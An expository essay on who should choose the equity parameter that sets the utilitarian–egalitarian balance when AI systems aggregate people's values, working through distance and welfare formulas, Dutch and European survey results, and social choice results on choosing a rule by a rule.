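# Who Chooses the Equity Parameter When AI Systems Aggregate People's Values

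## What the equity parameter is and what it does

Value alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act according to human values. Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues observe in *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (2024) that most of this research assumes a single set of values, whether one person's or a whole society's. A system that serves a town or a hospital has no such set, because the people it serves disagree. Its builders need an aggregation rule, a procedure that takes in many people's values or preferences and returns one result.

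Several aggregation rules contain an equity parameter, a number that sets how much weight the worst-off or most distant person gets relative to the total or the majority. Researchers call a rule utilitarian when the parameter is set at the extreme that favours the total or the majority, and egalitarian when it is set at the other extreme. People disagree on moral grounds about the right setting, so whoever picks it makes a value choice on behalf of everyone whose values the rule aggregates.

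### Measuring distance from a consensus

The rule takes a set of value systems as input. A value system is, roughly, a person's ranking of values together with a judgement of which actions promote or demote each value. Lera-Leri and colleagues list four components: the values at stake, the options open to the group, the person's view of how far each option serves each value, and the person's preferences among the values. The third component is needed because two people can hold the same value but interpret it differently. For example, people show respect at a funeral by wearing black in Western cultures and white in some Asian cultures. An earlier paper, *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (2022) by Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, expresses these judgements and preferences as numbers. A judgement runs from −1 (the action demotes the value) to 1 (the action promotes it). A preference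 between two values runs from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for indifference, so a person might favour environmental protection over economic development to a degree of 0.75.

Once value systems consist of numbers, a rule can search for the one that lies closest to everybody's. The result is the consensus value system, and the equity parameter fixes what "closest" means. For a single question the formula is

U_p = [Σ w_i |R_i − R_S|^p]^(1/p)

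R_i is person i's answer, R_S is the answer the rule assigns to society as a whole, and |R_i − R_S| is the gap between the two. The weight w_i is the person's influence, which can be 1 for everyone or can follow population if the "persons" are countries. Σ sums the terms over all the people. The exponent p, which can be any number from 1 upwards, is the equity parameter, and the consensus is whichever R_S makes U_p smallest. Real value systems involve many questions, and the sum then runs over those too. But one question is enough to show what p does, because for any finite p the rule can settle each question separately unless a further constraint links the answers.

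The formula raises each gap to the power p and adds the results, so a higher p gives large gaps more weight relative to small ones. At p = 1, a gap of 8 counts 8 times as much as a gap of 1. At p = 2 it counts 64 times as much, and at p = 3 it counts 512 times as much. As p grows without limit, only the largest gap matters.

Take five people who answer 1, 2, 2, 3 and 10 on a ten-point scale, each with a weight of 1.

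| p | Consensus | Sum of the five gaps | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (the median) | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 3.6 (the mean) | 12.8 | 6.4 |
| 3 | about 4.6 | about 15.8 | about 5.4 |
| ∞ | 5.5 (midpoint of the extremes) | 18.5 | 4.5 |

As p rises, the consensus moves closer to the most distant member and further from the group as a whole. The two ends of the range also respond to different facts. Changing the fifth person's answer from 10 to 100 would leave the p = 1 consensus at 2 but raise the mean to 21.6. Adding a thousand people who all answered 2 would leave the p = ∞ consensus at 5.5, at least 2.5 points from anyone's answer, but lower the mean to just over 2. Lera-Leri and colleagues prove that p = 2 always gives the weighted mean. They also show the same drift with 25 invented people in two dimensions, where the consensus starts in the middle of the main cluster and moves towards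 a few outliers as p increases.

They also define a transition point, the value of p whose consensus is equally far from the utilitarian and egalitarian consensuses. For the five people, that consensus is 3.75 and the transition point is about 2.1. Their calculations on Dutch and European surveys confirm that the transition point depends on the data, so the same p can lean utilitarian in one population and egalitarian in another.

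At the egalitarian end, the result depends on where the formula puts the weight. The formula above puts it outside the power, so it drops out at p = ∞, and a country of 80 million people counts as much as a country of three million. *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making* (Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar, 2024) raises the weight to the power p along with the gap, so the weight still affects the result. If the person at 10 has half the weight of the others, the first version still returns 5.5 at p = ∞, while the second returns 4. Two teams could therefore both report an egalitarian setting and get different answers from the same people.

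### The welfare version

Welfare economics has its own equity parameter, in a formula that starts from how well off each person is. Suppose a policy gives person i a utility u_i, a positive number for how well the policy serves that person. The power mean turns everyone's utilities into one score:

M = [Σ w_i u_i^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

The weights add up to 1, and ε (epsilon) measures inequality aversion. At ε = 0 the score is the ordinary average, so only total utility matters. At ε = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the score is defined as the formula's limit, the geometric mean. This ranks policies by the product of everyone's utilities, which economists call Nash welfare. As ε approaches infinity, the score tends toward the utility of the worst-off person.

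*Learning Social Welfare Functions* (Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the two ends with two people and two policies. One policy gives them utilities of 3 and 0, and the other gives them 1 each. The first has the higher sum, and the second has the higher minimum. In a slightly larger example, policy A gives three people 9, 9 and 1, and policy B gives each of them 5. Policy B scores 5 at every ε because everyone gets the same. Policy A scores 6.33 at ε = 0, 5.44 at ε = 0.5, 4.33 at ε = 1 and 2.45 at ε = 2, and falls below 5 once ε passes about 0.71. An official who sets ε at 0.6 would therefore choose A, and one who sets it at 0.8 would choose B, even if they agree on every fact about the three people.

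Many papers write the power mean in terms of its exponent, 1 − ε, and call that exponent p, the same letter used in the distance formula. Both p's mean "count the total" at 1, but they become more egalitarian in opposite directions. The distance formula adds up losses, and a high power magnifies large losses, so its egalitarian end is p = ∞. The power mean adds up gains, and a high power would magnify the gains of those who already have most, so its exponent must fall towards −∞ before the smallest utility dominates. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* (2021) derives from axioms that a fair rule needs an exponent of at most 1 for utilities and at least 1 for losses ("malfare"). *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (2024) explains this in terms of incentives, because on those sides of 1 the rule rewards a more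 equal distribution. Pardeshi and colleagues, who work with utilities, mistakenly label both −∞ and +∞ egalitarian in their list of special cases, although +∞ picks out the person who has most. Writing the power mean with ε avoids this confusion, because larger values of ε and of the distance formula's p both favour the person who is worst off.

### Why the labels need care

Operations researchers attached the philosophers' names to the distance formula. *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles* (González-Pachón and Romero, 2016) presents three ethical principles as special cases of minimising a distance. It assigns p = 1 to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, and p = ∞ to John Rawls, who argued that a just society puts its worst-off members first. It assigns Marx the requirement that everyone's gap be the same size, which later papers tend to drop because it often has no solution.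 It has none for the five people above, because only 2 is equally far from 1 and 3, and two of the five are already at 2, where their gap is zero. Salas-Molina and colleagues call p = 1 "maximum freedom" and p = ∞ "maximum fairness".

These labels depend on substituting distance for utility. Salas-Molina and colleagues put a minus sign in front of a person's distance from the consensus and treat the result as that person's utility, so disagreement is the only kind of loss counted. Someone with strong opinions and nothing at stake can then count as having lost the most in the group, while a destitute person who agrees with the consensus counts as having lost nothing.

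Which value of p is utilitarian depends on how a person's utility is assumed to fall with distance from their own position. Suppose a policy would give four people a gain of 1 each and a fifth person a loss of 10. The sum is −6, so a utilitarian rejects the policy even though four in five want it. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) calls this pull towards the strong opinions of small groups fanaticism, and counts it among the drawbacks of the utilitarian sum. The median, at p = 1, does nearly the opposite, since it ignores how far out the fifth person is. It maximises total utility only if everyone loses the same amount for each step away from their own position. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026) instead models a person's utility as a parabola that peaks at their own position. The sum of five such curves of equal width is greatest at the mean, so a utilitarian who accepted the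 parabolas would set p at 2.

"Egalitarian" has a similar problem. Setting p = ∞ protects the most distant person, who need not be the worst off in any other sense. Salas-Molina and colleagues give the example of a city where most people drive. The utilitarian principle yields a car park, and the egalitarian principle yields a bike lane for the cyclists, whom they describe as the worst-off group. In a city of mostly cyclists, the same formula would protect the drivers, rich or poor. In the five-person example, the person at 10 might be the landlord of the other four. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) uses a similarly narrow meaning for language models. In that paper, a model drafts a statement for a group with conflicting opinions. To measure "egalitarian welfare", the paper scores how well a model prompted with each member's opinion predicts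 the statement, then takes the lowest score, which belongs to the member whose opinion fits the wording least.

With more than one question, it is not obvious who is furthest from the consensus. Suppose one member is one point away on each of ten questions, and another is four points away on a single question and agrees on the rest. At p = ∞, the formula in Lera-Leri and colleagues uses the largest single gap, so it favours the second member. Salas-Molina and colleagues print that formula too, but also reproduce a method of calculation that first adds up each person's gaps. This favours the first member, whose gaps total ten points rather than four. The difference between the two methods gets little attention, but it determines whom an egalitarian setting protects.

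### The open question

The parameter has a definite effect on a given group's consensus, and anyone can check it. But neither the axioms nor any fact about the five people settles whether their consensus is 2, 3.6 or 5.5. *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning* concludes that power means are effectively the only reasonable family of rules. Requiring fairness as well restricts ε to zero or above, which still allows every degree of inequality aversion. Yet the choice of ε determines what an AI system has to do to count as aligned with the five people. A system that acts on 2 is aligned with them under one setting and misaligned under another.

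Most settings are also hard to explain in plain words. Salas-Molina and colleagues interpret three: p = 1 minimises the average gap, p = 2 makes the gaps as even as possible, and p = ∞ minimises the largest gap. They concede that other values are hard to interpret and that the choice of p "may be open to debate". Lera-Leri and colleagues leave the choice to a "decision-maker", without saying who that should be. The decision-maker must weigh a larger average gap for the many against a smaller one for the few.

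One could ask the five people themselves whether the group should decide in a utilitarian or an egalitarian way. Their answers would be principle preferences, which are distinct from their own values. *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, by Trevorrow and Ajmeri, gives the example of Charlie, a utilitarian who wants a new metro station near his house. If the city builds only in the most crowded districts, the decision follows the principle Charlie believes in, but he has a longer walk to the station. But principle preferences also conflict, and combining them takes another rule, which somebody must also choose.

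The dispute is therefore about legitimacy, or whether people who disagree with a decision still have reason to accept it. Four main candidates could choose the equity parameter. The system's designers can set it when they write the rule, as is usual in the methods that Trevorrow and Ajmeri review. A regulator or another public body can set it for every system of a certain kind. The stakeholders (the people whose values go into the rule or who live with its results) can vote on it. Or a procedure can compute it from everyone's principle preferences, an approach called meta-aggregation, which Trevorrow and Ajmeri propose as a replacement for the designer's judgement.

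## How much the setting changes the result in real survey data

Who sets the equity parameter, p, matters little if every setting gives about the same consensus. Two studies by Lera-Leri and colleagues show how much the results differ in practice. The first, from 2022, uses survey answers from 34 European countries. The second, from 2024, reworks those answers and adds a Dutch consultation on energy policy. Most settings of p rank people's values in the same order in the Dutch data. In the European data, raising p from 2 to 3 reverses the order when countries are weighted by population.

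### A Dutch consultation on energy policy

In 2020 the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked its residents what should guide its energy policy. According to TU Delft's *Energy in Súdwest-Fryslân*, 1,376 people took part. Each divided 100 points among six options, such as letting the municipality take the lead or leaving matters to the market, and explained the division in writing. Researchers found five recurring values in the explanations and estimated how each person ranked them. They counted the points a person gave an option towards every value linked to that option, then ranked the values by total.

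Lera-Leri and colleagues aggregated 795 of these value systems, weighting them all equally. The table shows each value's place in the consensus ranking, from 1 (first) to 5 (last).

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
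| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The researchers treat values within 0.05 of each other as tied. At p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature tie for first place, and the other three tie behind them. From p = 2 to p = 10, cost-effectiveness leads alone, nature comes second, and the other three still tie. At p = ∞, all five tie. Among 795 people, someone is likely to rank any given value first and someone else to rank it last, which places each value at the midpoint between first and fifth, which is third. Any other group with the same extremes would produce the same five-way tie, however everyone else ranked the values.

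Going from p = 1 to p = ∞ cuts the largest gap between a person's ranking and the consensus by 33%, from three places to two, and raises the average gap by up to 8%. The consensus at p = ∞ is a five-way tie, so the group gives up its ranking for what looks like a benefit to the minority. The p = 1 ranking has the smallest possible average gap by definition, but since the tie's average gap is at most 8% larger, that ranking does not represent people very closely either.

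The results are even less informative for the links between values and options, the other part of a value system. Each person's links form a table of 30 cells, five values by six options, with a 1 where the value matters to that person for that option and a 0 otherwise. At p = 2 the consensus is the average, so each cell shows the share of people who made the link. The highest share is 45.2%, for leadership and the option in which the municipality takes the lead. The lowest is 0.4%, for leadership and the option of becoming a major energy supplier to the rest of the country.

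At p = 1, all 30 cells are 0 because the median of a set of ones and zeros is whichever is more common, and no link has a majority. The result would be the same if nobody had linked any value to any option. At p = ∞, all 30 cells are 0.5 because every link has at least one person for it and one against it. Both tables give every option the same score on every value, so neither can help anyone choose an energy policy.

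High finite settings come close to the same problem. For ones and zeros, the consensus x satisfies

x / (1 − x) = [q / (1 − q)]^(1/(p − 1))

where q is the share of people who made the link. At p = 10, the link that 45.2% of people made gets 0.49, and the link that about three people made gets 0.35. The largest gap halves between p = 1 and p = ∞, from 1 to 0.5, but the average gap multiplies. Lera-Leri and colleagues put the increase at seven times. The shares in their own p = 2 table imply a starting average of about 0.09, and so an increase of between five and six times.

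The equity parameter also acts only on what the researchers put into the formula. Their estimate of each person's ranking starts from a table in which cost-effectiveness matters for all six options, so that value is initially credited with all 100 of a person's points. Later steps adjust the table to what each person wrote, but cost-effectiveness may keep some of this advantage. Fairness is not among the five values. TU Delft found that residents seldom gave it as a reason for their points but often raised it as a worry. One feared that the area would fill with windmills for the big Dutch cities. The researchers drew the five values from people's reasons, so the worry about a fair distribution was left out of the formula, and no choice of p can account for it.

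### Thirty-four European countries

The other data set comes from the large European Values Study, and each "person" in it is a country. Lera-Leri and colleagues take the share of citizens who call religion important as the country's preference for "religiosity", and the remaining share as its preference for "permissiveness". Germany, for example, scores 0.36 for religiosity and 0.64 for permissiveness. The judgements of actions come from two more questions, on whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples and whether divorce can be justified. Religious and non-religious citizens get separate scores, from −1 to 1. In 2022 Lera-Leri and colleagues stressed that they meant the example to illustrate the method, not to give realistic insights about European values. That caution is reasonable, since "permissive" here means only that religion is unimportant to someone.

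The first two columns of results below show the preference for religiosity, where a value above 0.5 means it is preferred to permissiveness. The last two show the judgement of parenthood by homosexual couples, with countries weighted by population.

| p | Religiosity, equal weights | Religiosity, population weights | Parenthood, religious citizens | Parenthood, non-religious citizens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
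| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 | 0.007 | 0.187 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 | −0.128 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 | −0.154 | 0.015 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 | −0.148 | −0.077 |

With population weights, permissiveness leads by 0.556 to 0.444 at p = 1 and by 0.505 to 0.495 at p = 2, but trails by 0.479 to 0.521 at p = 3. The consensus at p = 1 is the position of Austria, the country at which the running total of population passes half. The score for parenthood by homosexual couples is positive in both groups at p = 1 and negative in both at p = ∞, while at p = 2 and p = 3 the groups differ in sign. The score for divorce is positive throughout.

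When all countries have equal weight, parenthood by homosexual couples gets a negative score at every value of p. For religious citizens at p = 1, the score is −0.288 with equal weights and 0.007 with population weights. On this question, the choice of weights matters at least as much as the choice of p.

The drift towards religiosity comes from the most and least religious countries. Religion is important to 94% of Georgians and 22% of Czechs, and at p = ∞ the consensus is the midpoint of those two figures, 0.58. The drift does not depend on Georgia, although Lera-Leri and colleagues attribute it to that country. Without Georgia, the most religious country would be Montenegro, at 87%, and the midpoint would be 0.545, still on the religious side.

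Population weights matter less as p rises, because a country's pull on the consensus is proportional to its weight times its gap from the consensus raised to the power p − 1. If one country has 20 times the population of another, the smaller country pulls equally hard at p = 2 when its gap is 20 times as large. At p = 3 its gap needs to be about 4.5 times as large, and at p = 10 only 1.4 times. Lera-Leri and colleagues report that the weighted and unweighted results follow the same trend from p = 3 onwards. That holds for most of the scores, but at p = 3 the score for non-religious citizens' judgement of parenthood is still 0.015 with population weights and −0.029 without them.

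At the two ends of the scale, the formula can also have many equally good answers, which the published tables do not show. With equal weights, 17 countries prefer religiosity and 17 prefer permissiveness, so any consensus between Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51 gives the same total gap at p = 1. The reported result favours religiosity by 0.504 to 0.496, but some of the equally good answers favour permissiveness.

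Something similar happens with the judgements at p = ∞, where only the largest gap counts. The largest gap is on parenthood among non-religious citizens, whose scores run from −0.85 in Azerbaijan to 0.70 in Iceland. The best possible compromise leaves both countries about 0.775 away. Every other judgement can take any value that keeps its own gaps below 0.775. For non-religious citizens' judgement of divorce, the 2022 paper gives 0.234 and the 2024 paper gives 0.159, probably because both numbers solve the problem. For religious citizens' judgement of divorce, the software that solves the equation can return any value from about −0.21 to 0.27, so the egalitarian setting does not determine whether their consensus is for or against it.

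### Transition and limit points

Lera-Leri and colleagues divide the range of p into zones. At the transition point, the consensus is equally far from the consensus at each end of the range. They call settings below this point utilitarian and settings above it egalitarian. They also define a limit point, beyond which the consensus is approximately the same as at p = ∞. The European figures below use population weights.

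| Data | Transition point | Limit point |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch rankings of values | near 3 | 13 |
| Dutch links between values and options | near 3 | 15 |
| European preferences between values | between 2 and 3 | 6 |
| European judgements of actions | between 2 and 3 | 7 |

A setting of p = 10 is therefore fully egalitarian for the European data but not for the Dutch data. The effect of a setting can also differ within one data set. In 2022, Lera-Leri and colleagues found that p = 2.5 with population weights is egalitarian for judgements and slightly utilitarian for preferences. They conclude that users need to be able to set p separately for judgements and preferences, which gives whoever is in charge two equity parameters to choose.

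The limit point can mislead anyone who cares about the order of the values. In 2024 the researchers placed it where raising p by 1 lowers the total distance by less than a small fraction. But at p = 10 cost-effectiveness still ranks first and nature second in the Dutch consensus. The slow drift in the table suggests that the same order holds at p = 13, but it disappears at p = ∞.

With population weights, the transition point gives religiosity 0.512 and permissiveness 0.488. A group that adopted it as an automatic default, to avoid favouring either principle, would still favour one of the two values.

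### The guidance for decision-makers

Lera-Leri and colleagues offer "decision-makers" a procedure for choosing p:

1. Calculate the consensus at many settings and plot its distance from the utilitarian and egalitarian ends.
2. Mark the utilitarian, egalitarian and fully egalitarian zones, once for the preferences between values and once for the links between values and actions.
3. Combine the two. Settings below both transition points are jointly utilitarian, settings above both are jointly egalitarian, and any in between are mixed.

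The decision-maker should then look at how the gaps are spread at each setting before settling the trade-off between the many and the few.

This guidance is useful as a description of the options. A town council could learn from it, for instance, that p = 1 leaves the table of links empty. But it gives no reason to prefer one zone to another, and it doesn't say who the decision-maker is or what entitles them to choose. The decision-maker also studies the results before choosing, so someone who wants permissiveness to win can see that it wins at p = 2 but not at p = 3, then defend p = 2 as a moderate compromise between two ethical principles. Both papers list as future work a version in which each person picks their own p. That would share the choice among everyone, but it would need a new rule for combining the picks.

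*When Digital Mass Participation Meets Citizen Deliberation* (Itten and Mouter, 2022) describes how several bodies shared the decision in Súdwest-Fryslân itself. A panel of 45 citizens drafted the options, the wider public divided its points among them, and a citizens' forum turned the results into recommendations, which the municipal council approved unanimously. The forum expressed fairness as a principle in words. *Richtinggevende principes energiebeleid gemeente Súdwest-Fryslân* (2021), a document from VNG, the association of Dutch municipalities, lists its five guiding principles, one of which is attention to justice and a fair distribution. The council could accept that principle without deciding how much the majority should give up for it, but somebody has to decide that before a formula can be used.

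*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* questions whether a group needs a single consensus, which may represent nobody. Its method gives each person a tolerance, a limit on how far a shared value system may be from their own, and groups people within those limits. The paper reuses both data sets, with 876 Dutch participants and 36 countries. At a middle tolerance, the Dutch participants form eight groups. One group ranks supplying energy to the rest of the country first, and another ranks it last. The countries form two blocs, one mostly Western European and the other mostly Eastern European but including Italy and Portugal.

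People are closer to their own group's consensus than to a single consensus for everyone. But the researchers set the tolerance themselves in these tests, and the number of Dutch groups ranged from 45 at the strictest tolerance to one at the loosest. The paper suggests that the municipality could offer different policies in different areas. The groups would still need a way to settle decisions that have to be the same for everyone.

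### When people submit only rankings

All these calculations need numbers for how strongly people hold their views, but many group decisions have only ballots that rank the options. In *Optimal Voting*, Armstrong and Mattei (2026) ask which voting rule does best from such rankings for each setting of ε, the welfare version of the equity parameter. They show that, with many voters and any finite ε, no rule does better on average than a scoring rule, which gives each option a fixed number of points for each first place, second place and so on.

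The best score for each place in a voter's ranking depends on the setting ε. It is the average over voters of (u^(1−ε) − 1)/(1 − ε), or of log u if ε = 1, where u is the utility a voter gets from the option in that place. At ε = 0, the score is the average utility of a first choice, a second choice and so on. If utilities are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum, the scores fall in equal steps, which is the Borda rule. As ε rises, the scores for the middle places move closer to the score for first place. In the limit, the best rule is veto, where every option gets a point from each voter except the one who ranks it last. If ε goes far below zero, so that only the happiest person counts, the best rule becomes plurality, where only first places earn points.

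The winner can change well before those extremes. Suppose there are three options, with utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a first place is worth 1 point and a last place 0, the formula gives a second place 2/(4 − ε) points, which is 0.5 at ε = 0 and about 0.67 at ε = 1. Suppose also that 55 voters rank A first, B second and C last, while 45 rank C first, B second and A last. At ε = 0, A wins with 55 points to B's 50. At ε = 1, B wins with about 67. B overtakes A at an ε of about 0.36. Whoever picks the scoring rule for a ballot is therefore leaning towards some level of inequality aversion, even if nobody mentions one.

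These results rest on strong assumptions. Voters' utilities must be independent of one another and come from the same distribution, which must treat all options alike. No voter may be indifferent between two options, and the utilities must not be too widely spread. The proofs hold only as the number of voters grows without limit, except at ε = 0, and at ε = 1 with scores adjusted to the number of voters. The move towards veto also requires each voter's utilities for different options to be independent. It fails for utilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, because some of them come too close to zero.

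Armstrong and Mattei acknowledge that real electorates break the independence assumption, so they also ran simulations with 100 voters and 20 options. When some options were better than others for most voters, the best scores kept roughly the predicted shape. When they placed voters and options as points in a space and let utility fall with distance, the best scores often looked quite different. With the points spread evenly through a cube, the Borda rule came very close to the best score at every setting they tried, so a group with opinions like that could use the same ballot whatever it thought about equality.

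## Formal results on choosing a rule by means of a rule

If the five people with answers of 1, 2, 2, 3 and 10 choose p themselves, the rule that combines their opinions may have its own equity parameter, which someone must also set. Economists and political theorists have studied this regress since the 1960s, mostly for voting rules and constitutions. They have found several ways to end it, but most work less well for p than for an ordinary vote.

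### Unanimity as a stopping point

Buchanan and Tullock (1962), in *The Calculus of Consent*, ran into the regress when they asked which activities a society should decide on collectively. Citizens can't judge whether to hand an activity over to the group until they know whether the group will decide by simple majority, by full consensus or through a ruling class. But choosing the decision rule is also a collective decision. The group could make it under any of several rules, and would first have to choose among those. Buchanan and Tullock call this a problem of "infinite regression".

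Their way out is to require unanimity at the highest level. If every member wants a change that the group has the power to make, the change will happen under any rule, so it no longer matters which rule is in force. In *The Rule of Unanimity*, a later chapter of the book, they add that only unanimity protects a person from all the costs that other people's decisions can impose. They imagine many owners drilling into one oil pool. An owner with unusually modern equipment might welcome a collective limit on drilling but lose out under the quotas that a majority would vote for. If reaching agreement took no time or effort, a rational person would always support unanimity.

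Unanimous agreement is hard to reach, though, because any one person can block the group's entire gain. Each person therefore has a reason to hold out for a bigger share and to hide how little they would accept. Buchanan and Tullock expect this difficulty to grow with the size of the group, probably at an increasing rate, because people in larger groups feel less responsible if the talks fail. Majority rule makes holding out less profitable, since the others can replace a stubborn member with somebody from outside the coalition. People may therefore agree unanimously to make many of their later decisions by less than unanimity.

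That agreement is possible because people choosing a constitution don't know which side of later votes they will be on. The same uncertainty could help a group agree on p. Suppose the five expect many decisions like this one, and each is equally likely to be the outlier every time. A person's expected gap from the consensus is 2 points at p = 1 and 3.7 points at p = ∞. All five prefer p = 1 if harm grows in proportion to the gap, or p = 2 if it grows with the square of the gap. They no longer disagree, but they still have to judge how much worse large gaps are than small ones, which is the judgment p was meant to express. In many real cases, people lack this uncertainty. For example, a cyclist in a city of drivers knows which side she will be on.

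Unanimity also favours whatever is already in place. *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo* sets out two versions of this complaint before answering them. One is that the rule treats proposals unequally, because the status quo survives with less support than any replacement needs. The other is that it treats people unequally, because a minority that likes the status quo can impose it on everyone else.

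For the five people, every setting from p = 1 to p = ∞ gives a consensus between 2 and 5.5. Raising the consensus moves it away from the two people at 2, and lowering it moves it away from the person at 10. At least one person would therefore veto any change, and the group would keep whatever setting the designer started with.

Compensation could overcome the veto. Buchanan and Tullock treat unanimity as equivalent to a test of whether those who gain from a change can pay those who lose. Suppose each point of distance is worth one euro to everybody. Moving the consensus from 5.5 to 2 would be worth 12 euros in total to the other four people and cost the fifth person 3.5, so the four could pay the fifth to consent. The group would end up at p = 1 from any starting point. But if it started at p = 1, the fifth person would get no money, so the starting point would still decide who pays. Payments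 also make less sense when people disagree about, say, whether divorce can be justified.

Rae (1975) rejects the ideal of decision by consent as logically unattainable, because people in a political group can't escape being vulnerable to the authority of others. The veto at p = ∞ illustrates his point, since it protects the fifth person from the other four but makes those four live with a consensus they would have voted down.

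### Rules that choose themselves

Another way to end the regress is to look for a rule that would choose itself. Suppose a committee uses a voting rule to choose among options, then uses the same rule to choose among voting rules. The members rank the rules by the outcomes each would produce. *Self‐Selective Social Choice Functions Verify Arrow and Gibbard‐Satterthwaite Theorems* (Koray, 2000) defines a rule as self-selecting if it picks itself in this second vote. *Self-selective social choice functions* calls a rule that picks one of its rivals inconsistent, because it rejects itself according to its own rationale.

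Koray considers rules that meet two mild conditions. If everybody ranks the same option first, the rule picks that option (a weaker sense of unanimity than Buchanan and Tullock's). The rule also treats all options alike, whatever their names. Koray proves that such a rule picks itself against every set of rivals only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed person always gets their first choice. A dictatorship meets this test because the dictator most prefers the rules that deliver their favourite option, and dictatorship is always one of them.

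The title refers to two older impossibility theorems. Kenneth Arrow showed that no method except dictatorship can turn people's rankings of three or more options into a group ranking while meeting a few modest requirements. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed that every non-dictatorial voting rule that can elect any of three or more options sometimes rewards a voter for lying about their preferences. Among the rules Koray studies, a rule picks itself against all rivals if and only if it never rewards such lying and also ignores irrelevant options, so self-selection is a strong requirement.

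Much of the difficulty comes from considering "every possible set of rivals", most of which the committee will never face. *Self-selective social choice functions* uses a constitution to exclude inefficient rules before the vote. Somebody still has to adopt that restriction, although few people would object to it.

The economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson weakened the test in a different way. They studied votes between the status quo and a proposed change, where a rule is the number of votes a change needs. They called a rule self-stable if, under that rule, no other threshold could win enough votes to replace it. Even so, a group can have no self-stable rule. Suppose three people in a group of five want a threshold of two votes, the other two want a threshold of three, and everybody prefers thresholds closer to their own favourite. If the threshold is three, the first three people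 have enough votes to lower it to two, but then the other two have enough votes to raise it back to three. Thresholds of one, four and five aren't self-stable either, because all five people would vote to replace them.

Barberà and Jackson proved that a self-stable constitution always exists if the group can have one rule for ordinary decisions and another for amendments. In the example, the group could require two votes for ordinary changes and three for amendments. The two people who want a higher threshold could then never get it. A town could likewise protect p by requiring a two-thirds council vote to change it. This would make the setting last but wouldn't justify it, and the town would still need a reason for choosing two-thirds.

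### When the choice of rule stops mattering

A group can ignore the regress when every rule leads to the same result. Suppose 14 voters face three options. Ten rank them a, b, c, and four rank them b, c, a. The voters are considering plurality, the Borda rule and veto. Plurality and Borda pick a, while veto picks b, because nobody ranks b last.

Now the same people vote on the rule, and they care only about the outcome. The ten who want *a* to win rank plurality and Borda above veto but don't mind which of those two they get. Suppose four of them put plurality first and six put Borda first. The four who want *b* to win rank veto first, plurality second and Borda last.

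| Rule | Option it picks | Rule it picks | Option this leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | a | Borda | a |
| Borda | a | Plurality | a |
| Veto | b | Plurality | a |

None of the rules selects itself, but option a wins whichever rule the group uses to choose a rule, so adding another level would not change the outcome. The regress has converged, meaning that at some level all the rules lead to the same outcome.

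In the opposite case, a deadlock, the three rules (plurality, Borda and veto) pick three different options. Each person then ranks the rules in the same order as the options they pick, so each rule picks itself, and the same happens at every higher level. Self-selection by all three rules is therefore not enough to end the regress, which can also end without any of them being self-selecting.

In a very large society choosing among three options with these three rules, convergence and deadlock are practically the only possibilities. The regress converges with probability 98.2% if each voter is equally likely to have any of the six possible rankings, independently of the other voters, and with probability 98.8% if every possible division of the voters among the six rankings is equally likely. Under the first assumption, at least two of the rules pick different winners about 46.5% of the time,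 so the great majority of those disagreements disappear at a higher level.

These figures are encouraging, but they assume that everybody accepts the list of three rules, knows what each would produce and cares about nothing else. They also assume that voters' rankings are drawn at random, which isn't true of real electorates. Convergence requires only that at least one way of breaking voters' indifference between rules leads to agreement, although the final outcome is unique under a stricter assumption about how voters value ties.

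Abramowitz and Mattei (*Social Mechanism Design*, 2022) think the fear of infinite regress is unfounded because people's preferences about rules aren't arbitrary. They find it implausible that someone would insist on one type of voting rule for decisions, an incompatible type for choosing that rule, and plurality for choosing the type after that. They expect people to apply a few principles consistently at every level. They compare this with preferences along a line, where each person has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to preferences of that kind. The comparison is reasonable, but they assume that people's views about rules have such a structure and don't test it.

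Their own approach is to look for the decision that the most people will accept, since people can accept a decision for different reasons. Suppose three friends are choosing a restaurant. Two want restaurant A, and the third wants restaurant B but thinks majority rule is fair when nobody feels strongly. If they use majority rule, all three accept A, two because of the outcome and one because of the procedure.

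Acceptance can be much lower when each person accepts only one rule. Abramowitz and Mattei consider a group choosing between the status quo and one proposal, using any threshold from a simple majority to unanimity. If people care only about getting the outcome they voted for, majority rule satisfies at least half of them. If they care only about the rule and each accepts just one threshold, the most any method can guarantee is acceptance by two people, however large the group is.

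### A self-interested vote on p

None of these works discusses p, so the calculations below apply their ideas to it. Suppose first that the five people care only about how far the consensus is from their own answer. To choose among settings using a given p, the group puts each person's gap under each setting into the formula and picks the setting with the lowest score.

For any group, the formula at each p then selects that same p, because the consensus at p is defined as the position that minimises the formula at p. At p = 2, for example, the formula adds up squared gaps, and the p = 2 consensus scores 53.2, compared with 66 for the p = 1 consensus and 71.25 for the p = ∞ consensus.

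Koray's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns rules that use only rankings, whereas the distance formula uses the size of each gap. But every setting of p passes the self-selection test, so the test can't help anyone choose between them. The group is in a deadlock like the one with three voting rules, and the high convergence rates for elections are no reason to expect this group to converge.

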